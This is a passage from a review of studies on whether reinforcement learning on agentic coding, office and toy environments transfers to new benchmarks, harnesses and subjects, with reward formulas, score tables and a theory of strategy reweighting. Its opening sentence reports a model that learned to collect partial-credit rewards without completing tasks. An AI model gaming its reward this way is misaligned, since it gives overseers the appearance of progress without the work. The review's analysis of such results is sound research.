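Rewards can also teach the wrong habit. The August team at one stage scored the early parts of each trajectory separately, but dropped the scheme because the model learned to earn those scores without completing the task. Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, published in October, designed a reward to encourage particular habits. They trained Kimi K2.7 Code, a trillion-parameter model, by RL alone on 1,700 coding tasks. The agent changes an existing software project in 1,000 of the tasks and produces something in a command-line environment in the other 700.

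Two sets of tests grade a change to an existing project. One checks the requested behaviour, and the other checks that everything which worked before still works. With N_F tests of the new behaviour, each scored F_j between 0 and 1, the reward is

R = (1/N_F) × (F₁ + F₂ + … + F_{N_F}) if every test of existing behaviour passes, and R = 0 otherwise.

An agent that satisfies 3 of 12 new checks and breaks nothing receives a reward of 0.25, but one that satisfies all 12 and breaks one old feature receives 0. The invented example below uses four attempts at one task. The training used groups of eight attempts and calculated advantages as GRPO does.

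| Attempt | New checks passed | Old behaviour intact? | Reward | Advantage | Advantage if breakage cost nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 of 12 | Yes | 0.75 | +1.34 | +0.45 |
| B | 6 of 12 | Yes | 0.50 | +0.45 | −0.45 |
| C | 3 of 12 | Yes | 0.25 | −0.45 | −1.34 |
| D | 12 of 12 | No | 0 | −1.34 | +1.34 |

Attempt D did the most new work, but training makes attempts like it less likely because D broke something that had worked before. Without the rule about old behaviour, training would reinforce D the most.

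As in the office training, partial credit also lets the model learn from hard tasks that no attempt fully solves.

Mehta and colleagues connect this design to four habits they saw in the trained model. Because every requirement has its own checks, an agent that forgets one loses part of the reward. In a task with 20 requirements, the base model built almost the whole feature but put two functions in the wrong place and failed 16 of 137 tests. The trained model passed them all. Because the tests of new behaviour are hidden, the agent has to work out from the specification what to test. The base model tended to test cases its code already handled, while the trained model looked for cases that might show its code was wrong.

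The rule about old behaviour should teach an agent to note what it must leave alone. When asked to stop web pages from shifting as they load, the base model deleted two components it should have kept, while the trained model preserved them. Finally, the agent never sees a reference solution, so it must produce its own evidence that its work is correct. In one test, the trained model had to write a decompressor but had no compressed files to try it on, so it first wrote a compressor to make some.

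As in August, these examples come from tasks that the trained model newly solved. The link between reward and habit has also not been tested experimentally, because the team did not train a second model without the rule about old behaviour. Their figures suggest that the rule was not the main source of improvement on DeepSWE, a benchmark of new software features. The base model failed 83 runs there, but 84% of those runs broke nothing, and the median failed run passed 86% of the tests for the new feature. Most of these failures were nearly complete but had something missing, a problem that the partial credit for each requirement addresses more directly than the rule does.

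### Results on new benchmarks and harnesses

The team collected its training tasks before DeepSWE, Terminal-Bench 3 and 4, and SWE-Marathon appeared. SWE-Marathon's tasks, such as reproducing a software library, can take an agent hours, and no training task was on that scale. Four of the six benchmarks ran under mini-swe-agent, a harness much like the one used in training. The other two ran under Terminus 2 and Claude Code, which the model had not used in training.

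| Benchmark (tasks) | Harness | Base (%) | Trained (%) | Gain (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (731) | mini-swe-agent | 60.1 | 64.8 | +4.7 | −0.2 to 9.7 |
| DeepSWE (113) | mini-swe-agent | 31.0 | 43.4 | +12.4 | −0.2 to 24.4 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (89) | Terminus 2 | 67.4 | 82.0 | +14.6 | 1.8 to 26.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 3 (74) | mini-swe-agent | 1.4 | 12.1 | +10.7 | 2.5 to 20.8 |
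| Terminal-Bench 4 (66) | mini-swe-agent | 0.0 | 7.6 | +7.6 | 0.6 to 16.5 |
| SWE-Marathon (20) | Claude Code | 5.0 | 25.0 | +20.0 | −3.2 to 42.3 |

All six changes are in the same direction, although half of the intervals include zero. Terminal-Bench 4 is a revision of Terminal-Bench 3, so the team counted the two as one when it pooled the results. If training had made no difference, pooled gains this large would occur less than one time in a thousand. The August paper had no such statistical test, but this result, like that paper's, comes from a single training run.

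The evidence for transfer to new harnesses is weaker. On SWE-Marathon, the base model solved one task and the trained model solved five. For Terminal-Bench 2.1, the team took the base model's score from a public leaderboard and ran only the trained model. Leaderboard scores can differ from the team's own measurements even for the same model and harness. On DeepSWE, the base model scored 31.0% on the public leaderboard and 26.5% in the team's run. Part of the 14.6-point gain on Terminal-Bench 2.1 may therefore come from differences in how the two models were evaluated.

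Training and testing were also both in code, so this experiment cannot show that habits carry over from one subject to another. It does show improvement on new projects, on longer jobs and probably under new harnesses. The office study tests a different subject from the one used in training, but its gains are smaller and its statistical evidence is weaker. The two studies together make a better case than either alone, provided that the same kind of habit produces the gains in both.

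Changes in run length give some reason for caution here. After the coding training, the median run on DeepSWE fell from 150 steps to 98. After the customer-support training of GLM 4.6, the average Toolathlon run rose from 27.9 turns to 33.2, which Mehta and colleagues took as a sign of more thorough work. Both changes may be improvements, since an agent can save steps by repeating itself less and use more steps to check its work. But if both shorter and longer runs can count as better working habits, run length alone is weak evidence for the theory.

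All these training studies come from Surge AI, which has a commercial interest in the answer. It advertises "RL environments, off the shelf", and the company profile in AI Engineer's *Surge AI* lists Google, Anthropic and OpenAI among the customers for its datasets. Its founder and chief executive, Edwin Chen, is an author of all the papers. Other organizations built the outside benchmarks, which limits the room for favourable scoring, but Surge AI's commercial interest could still affect which results it publishes. The company has since reported another success, in which training on PDF documents improved Kimi K2.7 on professional tasks, including some without PDFs.

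The interest matters more for the explanations than for the scores. Mehta and colleagues credit the quality, diversity and realism of their customer-support environment, but they did not train on a cheaper or less realistic one for comparison. Ritchie and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare office tasks with an equal budget of coding tasks. A customer who wanted a better coding model might have gained more from the coding tasks.

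### One tool, many subjects

Chen and colleagues found a related effect when they tested their mathematics-trained Qwen2.5-7B on other subjects with the same code interpreter. Across GPQA (graduate-level science questions), TheoremQA (problems that require a theorem) and WebInstruct (a set of mixed questions), the original model averaged 44.7% without the interpreter and 38.7% with it. After RL on mathematics, the model averaged 53.2% with the interpreter.

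On the held-out tasks, the trained model scored 14.5 points higher than the original model with the interpreter and 8.5 points higher than the original model without it. The second figure better measures the practical benefit, because the interpreter lowered the original model's score. By that measure, the gain was uneven, at 13.2 points on WebInstruct, which includes some mathematics, and 3.2 on GPQA.

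Three other methods that trained models of the same size on mathematics with code reached averages between 48.9% and 52.1%, so the effect doesn't depend on one team's training method. Chen and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model that scored 51.8% without the tool and 62.0% with it.

Part of what transferred was probably the ability to write a valid tool call. The reward gave points for correct formatting as well as correct answers, and the share of well-formed output rose from about 30% to 100% during training. Without this two-part reward, the 7B model lost its advantage on WebInstruct over the original model working without the interpreter, scoring 60.2% against 60.4%. But it kept most of its gain in mathematics, solving 37.5% of the problems from the AIME 2024 competition against 3.2% for the original.

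In one of the paper's examples, the model carries a useful habit into another subject without the knowledge to go with it. The problem is to find the final pressure of one of the gases in a reaction with an equilibrium constant of 0.060. The model's program puts a candidate solution back into the equilibrium formula, as a mathematician would check a root. (The paper prints the result as 0.599, but the formula gives 0.060, as required.) However, the program uses pressures in torr, and by the usual convention a constant like this refers to atmospheres. By that convention, the answer should be about 265 torr, but the program gives about 37. The check confirmed the arithmetic but could not detect the wrong unit, because it used the same unit.

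### Training against a particular mistake

*SEAL* (Hu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) also changed the tools between training and testing. It trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 400 multi-turn tasks from BFCL version 3, then tested it on Tau2Bench and parts of BFCL version 4, whose tools never appeared in the training.

In the main example, a user wants the price of a flight from Rivermist to Stonebrook. The untrained model guesses the airport codes RVM and STB. The tool returns a message that no route is available for those airports, and the model tells the user that there is no direct flight. Ordinary RL gives this attempt a reward of zero, the same as any other failure.

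SEAL adds fixed rules that label the outcome of each turn, such as a missing call, a needless call or a wrong change to the database. The training uses these labels in two ways. First, the harness adds hints about the kinds of mistake the model keeps making, such as to resolve a missing prerequisite before trying again. The hints don't contain the correct call or the answer, and the researchers remove them before testing.

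Second, the labels change how strongly each attempt counts in the update. In a group with two successes and six failures, every failure would normally receive an advantage of −0.58. At the start of training, a needless tool call has a weight of 2.0 and a successful turn has a weight of 1.0. If half the turns in a failed attempt contain a needless call and the other half succeed, the attempt's weight is 1.5 and its advantage becomes −0.87, so the update moves the model away from that attempt more strongly. As training continues, labels that are frequent and rarely accompany success gain weight.

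After this training, when the model gets the same error without a hint, it looks up the airport codes and tries again. SEAL and ordinary RL were scored on the same 400 tasks.

| Test of Qwen2.5-7B | Before training (%) | Ordinary RL (%) | SEAL (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL version 3, multi-turn (held-in) | 14.00 | 30.75 | 40.25 |
| BFCL version 4, web search and memory | 9.17 | 10.26 | 12.71 |
| Tau2Bench, average of three domains | 16.11 | 17.19 | 20.79 |
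| Tau2Bench, retail only | 16.67 | 19.30 | 26.32 |

The scores in the last row correspond to 19, 22 and 30 of the 114 retail tasks solved. Hu and colleagues trained each version only once, so the eight-task difference between SEAL and ordinary RL could be partly chance. The flight example also comes from BFCL version 3, so it shows the new habit on a familiar kind of task. The researchers did not trace the rise in the retail score to the same habit.

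The results still support a narrower version of this view, that general habits carry over best when the training targets them. Ordinary RL raised the held-in score by almost 17 points but each of the two held-out averages by only about one point. Other researchers have found similarly small gains after training in a single environment.

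## The view that gains stay close to the training environment

On this view, a model trained with RL mainly learns which commands work in its training environment, what the replies mean and which shortcuts earn the reward. The reward depends only on performance in that environment, so any gain elsewhere is incidental and may be small. Performance elsewhere can even fall, as Liu and colleagues found when they tracked scores in unseen environments during RL. The most detailed evidence from agents is the five-environment grid of Xi and colleagues.

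### Training in one environment at a time

To fill in this grid, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO and averaged the scores from eight attempts at each task. TextCraft involves Minecraft crafting, ALFWorld involves household chores, and BabyAI is a grid world. The table gives the 7B model's scores in percent, rounded to one decimal place, and its gains in percentage points.

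| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI | Held-in gain | Mean held-out gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 | – | – |
| WebShop | 86.5 | 33.3 | 40.8 | 24.1 | 79.2 | +57.91 | +4.75 |
| SearchQA | 47.1 | 46.1 | 35.3 | 16.8 | 80.3 | +14.93 | +5.91 |
| TextCraft | 38.3 | 32.2 | 80.9 | 31.5 | 78.0 | +47.25 | +6.65 |
| ALFWorld | 34.3 | 29.6 | 36.1 | 92.0 | 72.9 | +65.44 | +3.13 |
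| BabyAI | 10.3 | 29.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | 88.8 | +21.79 | −3.23 |

Averaged over the five rows, the held-in gain is 41.5 points and the held-out gain is 3.44 points, about a twelfth as much. For the 3B model, the gains are 50.7 and 3.32 points.

Despite these small held-out gains, a model can still learn more than its specific training tasks. When Xi and colleagues trained the 7B model only on the easy half of WebShop, its score on the hard half rose from 17.4% to 77.5%. Training on the hard half raised it to 81.4%, so training on easy tasks gave about 94% of the benefit. In this case, the gains carried over to harder tasks in the same environment but mostly not to other environments. This contrast is the best argument that gains stay close to the training environment, because both results came from the same model, algorithm and scoring.

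The held-out mean also depends heavily on BabyAI, which has just 90 test tasks. Training in any of the other four environments improved the 7B model's BabyAI score, by 10.6 points on average. The average gain was 4.2 points in TextCraft and 3.9 in WebShop, while scores in SearchQA barely moved and those in ALFWorld fell by 1.4. Without BabyAI, the mean held-out gain would be only 1.7 points.

*Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play* (2026) supports a more gradual version of the view. It trained an agent in generated environments with hidden rules and grouped its tests by what had changed. The mean gain, in the study's own score, was 0.56 on held-out tests from the training families and 0.63 on new families of optimization problems, so "close to the training environment" can include new problems of a similar kind. The gain fell to 0.24 and 0.16 in two groups that changed the structure of the decision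 or restricted how the agent could probe the rules. On ten parts of BFCL version 4, which shares no interface with the training, the gain was 2.84 points.

### Why some training helped and some did harm

In the worst result in the grid, the 7B model's WebShop score fell from 28.59% to 10.25% after training in BabyAI. In BabyAI the agent can choose from a list of valid actions, such as "go to red ball 1" or "pickup green key 1", while in WebShop it has to compose a search query or find the right thing to click on a long page. Xi and colleagues conclude that the agent came to depend on the list and got worse at reasoning over many steps, so it often failed to produce a usable action when the list was missing.

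The 3B model's results make this explanation less convincing. It trained with the same list, yet its WebShop score rose from 15.30% to 28.36%. Its ALFWorld score fell from 13.19% to 4.50%, while the 7B model's rose slightly. Dependence on the list alone would not explain why the damage appeared in a different environment at each model size. Training a copy in BabyAI without the list would test the explanation directly, but Xi and colleagues report no such run.

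They also explain why agents trained elsewhere rarely improve in ALFWorld and SearchQA. Both environments check actions strictly and reward only success at the end. ALFWorld's standard reply to an invalid action is "Nothing happens", so the agent can't tell whether it used the wrong command, named the wrong object or stood in the wrong place. An agent that starts with slightly wrong commands therefore gets no help in correcting them.

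Strict checks and sparse rewards cannot fully explain why ALFWorld is harder, however. TextCraft matches ALFWorld on all five properties in the researchers' classification: how dense the reward is, how strictly actions are checked, whether valid actions are listed, whether the tasks need world knowledge and whether observations are structured. Yet TextCraft scores rose after training in each of the other environments, for both model sizes. The uninformative error message may make ALFWorld harder, but nobody tested this by changing only the message.

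The clearest success is the transfer from SearchQA to WebShop, where the 7B model gained 18.48 points and the 3B model gained 7.67. In an example analysed by Xi and colleagues, the base model pastes the customer's whole request into the shop's search box, gets many irrelevant products and chooses one from the wrong category. The model trained on SearchQA searches for the key details, picks out the relevant information from the results and selects the right item. This recognizable strategy carried over to a different subject and interface.

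Transfer in the opposite direction was much weaker. WebShop training raised the 7B model's SearchQA score by only 2.09 points. There was less room for improvement in SearchQA, where direct training added 14.93 points, but the gap remains when transfer is measured as a share of the gain from direct training. SearchQA training produced 32% of the direct-training gain in WebShop, while WebShop training produced 14% of the direct-training gain in SearchQA. Predicting transfer between two environments therefore requires considering its direction as well as their similarity.

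In one SearchQA example, an agent trained on household chores in ALFWorld lacks the relevant strategy. Neither it nor the SearchQA-trained agent succeeds at first. The SearchQA-trained agent recovers by making its queries more specific, but the ALFWorld-trained agent repeats nearly the same search and answer until it fails.

To see whether such problems were common, Xi and colleagues used GPT-5-mini to sort failed attempts into eight types. In WebShop, losing track of earlier steps or results accounted for 4.3% of failures among agents trained there and 21.9% among agents trained in other environments. Overconfidence, where an agent accepts an answer without further checking, made up more than 10% of failures in every setting. These findings conflict with the office study by Ritchie and colleagues, in which keeping track of facts and checking results were among the habits that seemed to carry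 over. But the WebShop comparison covers only trained agents, so it doesn't show whether the base model lost track just as often.

### Adding more environments

If gains are local, a developer can still train the model in each environment where it will work. Xi and colleagues tested this by training the 7B model in one environment and then in another, for all 20 ordered pairs. After training in WebShop and then TextCraft, the model scored 82.50% in TextCraft, slightly better than the 80.88% from TextCraft training alone. Its WebShop score fell only from 86.50% to 86.32%.

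Models kept the earlier skill in this way for most pairs of environments, but not all. Training in SearchQA after TextCraft cut the TextCraft score from 80.88% to 71.63%. A model trained in ALFWorld and then BabyAI scored 75.59% in BabyAI, compared with 88.79% for a model trained only in BabyAI.

Training in a second environment did little to improve scores in the environments that remained unseen. Averaging the published scores over all 20 pairs gives a gain of 3.8 points over the base model in the three remaining environments, compared with 3.4 points in the four unseen environments after training in one. Some pairs did much better, such as ALFWorld followed by SearchQA, which raised the WebShop score to 53.04%, higher than either achieved alone. BabyAI still did harm when added after TextCraft, lowering the WebShop score from 38.30% to 23.00%.

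The order of training also mattered, with BabyAI followed by SearchQA scoring 15.63 points higher on TextCraft and 10 points higher on ALFWorld than the reverse order. Xi and colleagues suggest that moving from an environment with detailed feedback to one with little feedback works like a course that gets gradually harder. They also trained models in all five environments, and training in sequence did about as well as mixing the data. This shows that one small model can learn to perform all five tasks, but there was no unseen environment left in which to measure transfer.

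### From mathematics and code to law, finance and medicine

A similar boundary appears in work on reasoning without tools. *Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), by a different team from *SEAL*, combines an observational study of existing models with a controlled experiment. In both, the model reads a question and writes an answer, and any program it writes runs only during grading. The results are therefore evidence about whether reasoning transfers between subjects, not about the use of unfamiliar tools.

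The observational study covers 18 open-weight models that other developers had trained with RL. Hu, Zhu and colleagues compared each model with its base model on 16 benchmarks in mathematics, code and what they call knowledge-intensive reasoning, which includes law, finance, medicine and checking claims against tables. On average, accuracy rose by 2.87 points in the domains a model was trained on and fell by 3.19 points in the others. Models trained on mathematics, code or both gained 11.08 points in mathematics and 5.82 in code, but lost 0.27 in knowledge-intensive reasoning.

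These averages depend heavily on two models from one family, Absolute Zero Reasoner, whose 7B and 14B versions gained 30.12 and 25.01 points in their training domain. Their base models scored 0.5% and 5.0% on MBPP, a set of easy programming problems on which the family's smaller 3B base model scored 67.3%. The larger base models probably knew how to solve many of the problems but didn't give answers that the grader could use, so much of their gain may come from fixing the format. Without these two models, the average gain in the training domains disappears (−0.2 points), while the average change elsewhere is still a loss (−3.7 points).

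The controlled experiment avoids much of this difficulty by starting from a single model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. The team trained three copies with GRPO under the same settings, each on 40,000 problems from one domain. The table shows accuracy in percent on eight of the 16 benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Base model | Trained on mathematics | Trained on code | Trained on knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
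| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 27.9 | 31.9 | 29.6 | 32.3 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 74.7 | 78.9 | 70.0 | 75.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (code) | 17.5 | 20.3 | 15.8 | 18.3 |
| MBPP (code) | 47.4 | 51.4 | 54.0 | 49.3 |
| LegalBench (law) | 58.6 | 58.5 | 59.1 | 58.4 |
| FinBench (finance) | 52.0 | 44.7 | 47.2 | 41.4 |
| MedQA (medicine) | 26.1 | 23.3 | 22.2 | 22.1 |
| PubMedQA (medicine) | 61.6 | 63.6 | 66.2 | 63.6 |

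Training on mathematics helped with code, while training on code had mixed effects on mathematics. Neither kind of training changed the law score much, both lowered the finance score, and in medicine one benchmark fell while the other rose. Across all benchmarks, the model trained on mathematics gained 3.13 points in mathematics and lost 1.81 in the other domains, and both changes were statistically significant.

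Hu, Zhu and colleagues explain the pattern by how similar the reasoning is. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 solve sample problems and GPT-4o label each step as planning, calculation, checking and so on. Then they compared how often each label occurred in each domain, using the Jeffreys divergence, which is zero for identical distributions:

J(P, Q) = Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ) ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

Here pᵢ and qᵢ are the shares of label i in the two domains. The divergence was 0.18 between mathematics and code, 0.29 between mathematics and the knowledge-intensive domain, and 0.69 between code and the knowledge-intensive domain. Gains transfer most readily between mathematics and code, the pair with the smallest divergence. But mathematics is much closer than code to the knowledge-intensive domain on this measure, and training on mathematics, like training on code, brought no overall gain there.

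A more basic problem is that training on knowledge-intensive questions did not help in that domain. The third copy lost 10.6 points on FinBench and 4.0 on MedQA, although it gained in mathematics. If direct practice fails to raise these scores, they are a poor test of whether mathematical reasoning can transfer. A model with 1.5 billion parameters may lack the financial and medical facts the questions require. Hu, Zhu and colleagues also suggest that law, medicine and finance have no common pattern of reasoning, so practice in one does little for the others.

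Their other runs mostly fit the view that gains are local. When they trained on mathematics for longer, the gain in mathematics grew from 1.74 points after 100 updates to 4.72 after 1,200, and the loss elsewhere grew from 0.31 to 1.47. But training on mathematics didn't always cause a loss elsewhere. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct gained 6.47 points in mathematics and 1.41 outside it.

### Are the models too small?

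The main objection is that these experiments use small models in simple environments. Mehta and colleagues got their positive results with Qwen3.5-122B-A10B and the trillion-parameter Kimi K2.7 Code, trained on hundreds of varied tasks. A large model may already know enough about spreadsheets and software that training mainly improves how it organizes its work, whereas a small model in a grid world may have to learn how the grid world works, which doesn't help it elsewhere.

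The two studies' results are closer than their interpretations suggest. On the five outside benchmarks, the office-trained model gained 5.4 points on average, compared with 3.4 for the 7B model in the grid. The held-in gains differ more, at 17.5 points for office work and 41.5 in the grid, so a similar outside gain looks substantial in one study and negligible in the other. The tests differ too much for an exact comparison, but small outside gains are not limited to small models.

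The two sizes in the grid had almost the same mean held-out gain, but the separate results are less consistent, so size may still matter.

| Trained in | Mean held-out gain, 3B (points) | Mean held-out gain, 7B (points) |
|---|---|---|
| WebShop | +6.29 | +4.75 |
| SearchQA | +4.69 | +5.91 |
| TextCraft | −0.66 | +6.65 |
| ALFWorld | +4.91 | +3.13 |
| BabyAI | +1.40 | −3.23 |
| All five | +3.32 | +3.44 |

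In six of the 20 combinations of training and test environment, one model improved while the other got worse. The agreement between the means may therefore be partly a coincidence, and comparing 3B and 7B models gives little evidence about a 122B model. Xi and colleagues do not report how much results vary between repeated training runs, so some of these opposite results may also be due to chance.

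Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, trained Qwen2.5 models from 0.5B to 72B on mathematics with GRPO and repeated each configuration three times. Larger models learned more from the same number of problems, and their scores rose on other mathematical benchmarks. Scores in programming and science stayed flat throughout training at every size. On a set of logic puzzles, larger models got worse, most clearly at 14B.

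This is the strongest evidence that size alone does not produce transfer between subjects, but it has limits. The programming test has 164 problems, and the science and logic tests have 200 each. At 50% accuracy, the standard error on 200 questions is about 3.5 percentage points, so gains as small as those in the grid would be hard to detect in a single run. The models also had no tools and wrote one answer per problem, so habits such as keeping track of requirements had little chance to matter.

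Model size did help in a study of nearer transfer. In *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed*, Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Instruct models of 3B, 7B and 32B to calculate probabilities in networks of ten yes-or-no variables. The questions were of three types: how likely one variable is after another has been observed, what happens if someone sets a variable to a chosen value, and what would have happened if a variable had been different. The researchers trained models on one type and tested them on the others. The disadvantage of training on a different type from the one tested generally shrank as model size increased.

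The behaviour of the 3B models suggests a reason. Before RL, they tried to work through the calculation but rarely succeeded. After it, they gave an answer without the intermediate steps, while the larger models kept reasoning step by step. RL can strengthen a method only if the model sometimes gets the right answer with it, so a very small model may have no useful method to transfer. But all the questions concerned the same kind of network, and the models again used no tools.

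For tool use, Szot and colleagues used SFT to train three sizes of Qwen3.5 to imitate GLM-5.2 on the same 32,768 synthetic tasks. The table shows success rates in percent on outside benchmarks before and after training.

| Benchmark | 4B | 9B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld | 14.7 → 45.0 | 26.4 → 56.2 | 61.5 → 74.1 |
| ASTRA-Bench | 57.4 → 72.3 | 71.8 → 75.5 | 80.2 → 79.3 |
| BFCL, multi-turn | 27.3 → 48.8 | 39.3 → 49.9 | 54.4 → 61.5 |

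The largest model gained the least on all three, only partly because it started highest and had less room to improve. On BFCL, training also removed a smaller share of the 27B model's failures (16%) than of the 9B model's (17%) or the 4B model's (30%). A large model may have less to learn from imitating GLM-5.2, so the result might not hold for RL, where a model learns from its own attempts.

*Breaking Barriers* concludes that larger models do not generalize better, but its evidence is weak. Across four model families, the larger versions gained an average of 9.56 points more in-domain and 7.98 points more out-of-domain than the smaller ones. These differences depend on the Absolute Zero Reasoner family, whose base scores are oddly low. In the other three families, the larger versions gained an average of 1.7 points less in-domain and 1.4 points more out-of-domain, and one of those families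 also changed base models between sizes.

The objection about simple, single environments has more support than the one about size. He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen3 agents with RL and varied the number of environments, the number of tasks and the number of attempts at each task separately. They measured error as L = −log p, where p is the success rate on held-out tests, and fitted

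L = K·D^(−α) + L_∞

where D is the quantity they varied, K is a constant and L_∞ is the error that remains however large D becomes. A larger α means that adding more of that quantity helps faster.

In software engineering, where the test repositories were absent from training, α for the 8B model was 0.39 for environments, 0.24 for tasks and 0.10 for attempts. Doubling the number of environments would remove about 24% of the reducible error, compared with 15% for doubling the tasks and 7% for doubling the attempts. The order was the same for the 4B model, with values of 0.36, 0.21 and 0.09. In a separate experiment on mathematics with code, He and colleagues found that extra tasks brought almost no gain when the model was trained in only a few environments.

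Training in a single environment is therefore unfavourable for transfer even at a fixed model size, and the grid of Xi and colleagues may understate what varied training can do for small models. Their two-environment runs show that adding a second environment is not enough by itself. To separate the effects of size and variety, researchers would need to train small and very large models by RL on the same tools, once in a single environment and once in many. No such experiment seems to have been published by early December 2026.

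## The view that training reweights strategies the model already had

Xi and colleagues found that training in BabyAI cut the 7B model's WebShop score by almost two thirds but nearly doubled the 3B model's. Both models were trained on the same tasks with the same reward, and neither score should have changed so much if the gains were confined to BabyAI. Reweighting could explain the difference. If RL mainly changes how often a model uses each strategy it already had, the same training can affect two models differently because they used those strategies at different rates beforehand.

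### More reliable on fewer problems

The best-known evidence comes from tasks without tools. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with RL-trained versions on mathematics, code and problems with images. The mathematics comparison covered Qwen2.5 models from 7B to 32B and Llama-3.1-8B. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them on every benchmark with tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32B base model solved about 9% more problems within 128 attempts than its trained version. In a separate run, Pass@1 (the success rate with one attempt) on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while Pass@256 (the success rate within 256 attempts) fell.

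A model given many attempts can also reach a correct answer by guessing. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to hard problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. Of the 25 problems that the base model solved, but in less than 5% of attempts, 24 had at least one sound solution. The same pattern appeared in coding, where a program is unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck.

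They also argued that the trained models' solutions were already within the base models' reach. Their evidence was perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a model. For a response of T tokens,

PPL = exp(−(1/T) × Σ log P(token))

where P is the probability the base model gives each token after the ones before it. The trained model's responses had low perplexity, similar to the responses the base model itself was most likely to write. This part of the evidence is thin, since it covers two competition problems and 16 responses from each model. Perplexity also averages over tokens, so a long solution can look ordinary at every step and still be extremely improbable as a whole.

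### The same mathematics, two models

Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT with GRPO on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. They tested both on four mathematical benchmarks and 14 others. The table gives some of the scores, in percent, before and after training.

| Benchmark | Qwen3-14B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 14.3 → 33.1 | 25.9 → 28.4 |
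| CodeContests (programming) | 21.0 → 23.6 | 24.4 → 21.0 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 42.4 → 47.3 | 38.1 → 35.9 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 54.3 → 66.1 | 69.3 → 65.0 |
| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 50.0 → 63.5 | 76.5 → 68.1 |
| ToolUse (writing a tool call) | 30.9 → 22.7 | 43.3 → 52.6 |
| CoQA (questions about a passage) | 11.8 → 53.6 | 52.3 → 78.6 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 66.2 → 59.6 | 69.3 → 68.1 |

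On eight of the 14 benchmarks outside mathematics, one model improved while the other got worse, although a few of these changes were under one point. So the training data alone cannot determine what transfers.

Another difference between the two models is that Gemma had already learned to follow instructions, while Qwen had only been pretrained. Qwen may therefore have gained simply by learning to answer in a form the grader accepts, which need not involve any change of strategy. Its jump on CoQA looks suspicious for that reason. *Same Answer, New Box* (2026) traces about 80% of the out-of-domain gain of two RL-trained versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B to answer format.

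Cheng and colleagues examined strategies directly by collecting 16 responses from Qwen before training and 16 after training to each of 240 questions in mathematics, science and programming. A language model described the approach in each response, then grouped the descriptions without information about which model had written the response or whether the answer was right. The average number of distinct strategies per question fell from 3.24 before training to 2.66 after training (95% interval for the change, −0.78 to −0.38).

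One programming question asks for the smallest difference between two array elements that are at least x positions apart. Of the base model's 16 responses, eight searched a sorted list for the nearest value, six compared pairs with nested loops, and two sorted the positions by value. After training, all 16 responses used the sorted-list search.

Yet 12.7% of the trained model's responses used a strategy that appeared in none of the base model's 16 responses to the same question. In one case, the base model always compared every pair of matching positions, while 11 of the trained model's 16 responses used a binary search.

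Some of this could be luck, since 16 responses can easily miss a rare strategy. But if the base model uses a strategy with probability p, the chance that it is missing from 16 responses and turns up in the next is p(1 − p)¹⁶, which is at most about 2.2%. Reaching 12.7% by chance alone would take about six such rare strategies per question. The shift in preferences is therefore probably real, but a sample of 16 cannot show whether the base model used the "new" strategies rarely or never.

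### The two-stage model

To explain these results, Cheng and colleagues describe a model that first chooses a strategy z for a problem x and then produces an answer y:

π(z, y | x) = π(z | x) × π(y | x, z)

Their main result concerns the first factor, the choice of strategy. Suppose the trained model meets a new task x′. Each training problem xᵢ has some overlap with it, which depends on how similar the model's internal features φ are for the two:

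c(x′, xᵢ) = φ(x′)·φ(xᵢ) / ‖φ(xᵢ)‖²

The support for a strategy is the sum of these overlaps over all the training problems on which the strategy works. So a strategy gets a lot of support if it works on many training problems that resemble the new task.

RL often includes a penalty, with weight β, for moving away from the base model. When β is small and training has converged, the probability of a strategy on the new task is approximately proportional to

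π₀(z | x′) × exp(support(z) / β)

where π₀ is the base model. Small differences in support then have enormous effects. If one strategy has support 0.9 and another 0.6, training multiplies the odds in favour of the first by e³, or about 20, when β = 0.1, and by about 10¹³ when β = 0.01. As β approaches zero, only the strategies with the most support survive.

Cheng and colleagues call this surviving set S(x′). Among its members, the trained model keeps the base model's relative preferences. If M(x′) is the set of strategies that are valid for the new task, the chance of choosing a valid one becomes

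π_RL(M | x′) = π₀(S ∩ M | x′) / π₀(S | x′)

In words, the trained model behaves like the base model restricted to the strategies that training supported most.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the base model derives the answer with probability 0.5, enumerates cases with probability 0.3 and calls a tool with probability 0.2. Training supports only derivation, so S contains just that strategy and π₀(S) = 0.5. Suppose also that the model always carries out a valid strategy correctly.

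If the new task accepts either derivation or the tool, the chance of success rises from 0.7 to 0.5 / 0.5 = 1. If it accepts only the tool, S and M do not overlap, so the chance of success falls from 0.2 to 0 and pass@16 falls from 1 − 0.8¹⁶ ≈ 0.97 to 0.

The tool's probability is exactly zero only in the limit. With β = 0.1 and a support of 0.9 for derivation, it would be about 0.005%, which is still far too small to matter in 16 attempts.

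On a task that has no overlap with any training problem, the model would use each strategy with the same probability as before training, because training would support every strategy equally. On this theory, mathematical training harms an airline agent only if the airline task is similar enough to the mathematics to trigger the same preferences but needs a different strategy.

### What the theory assumes

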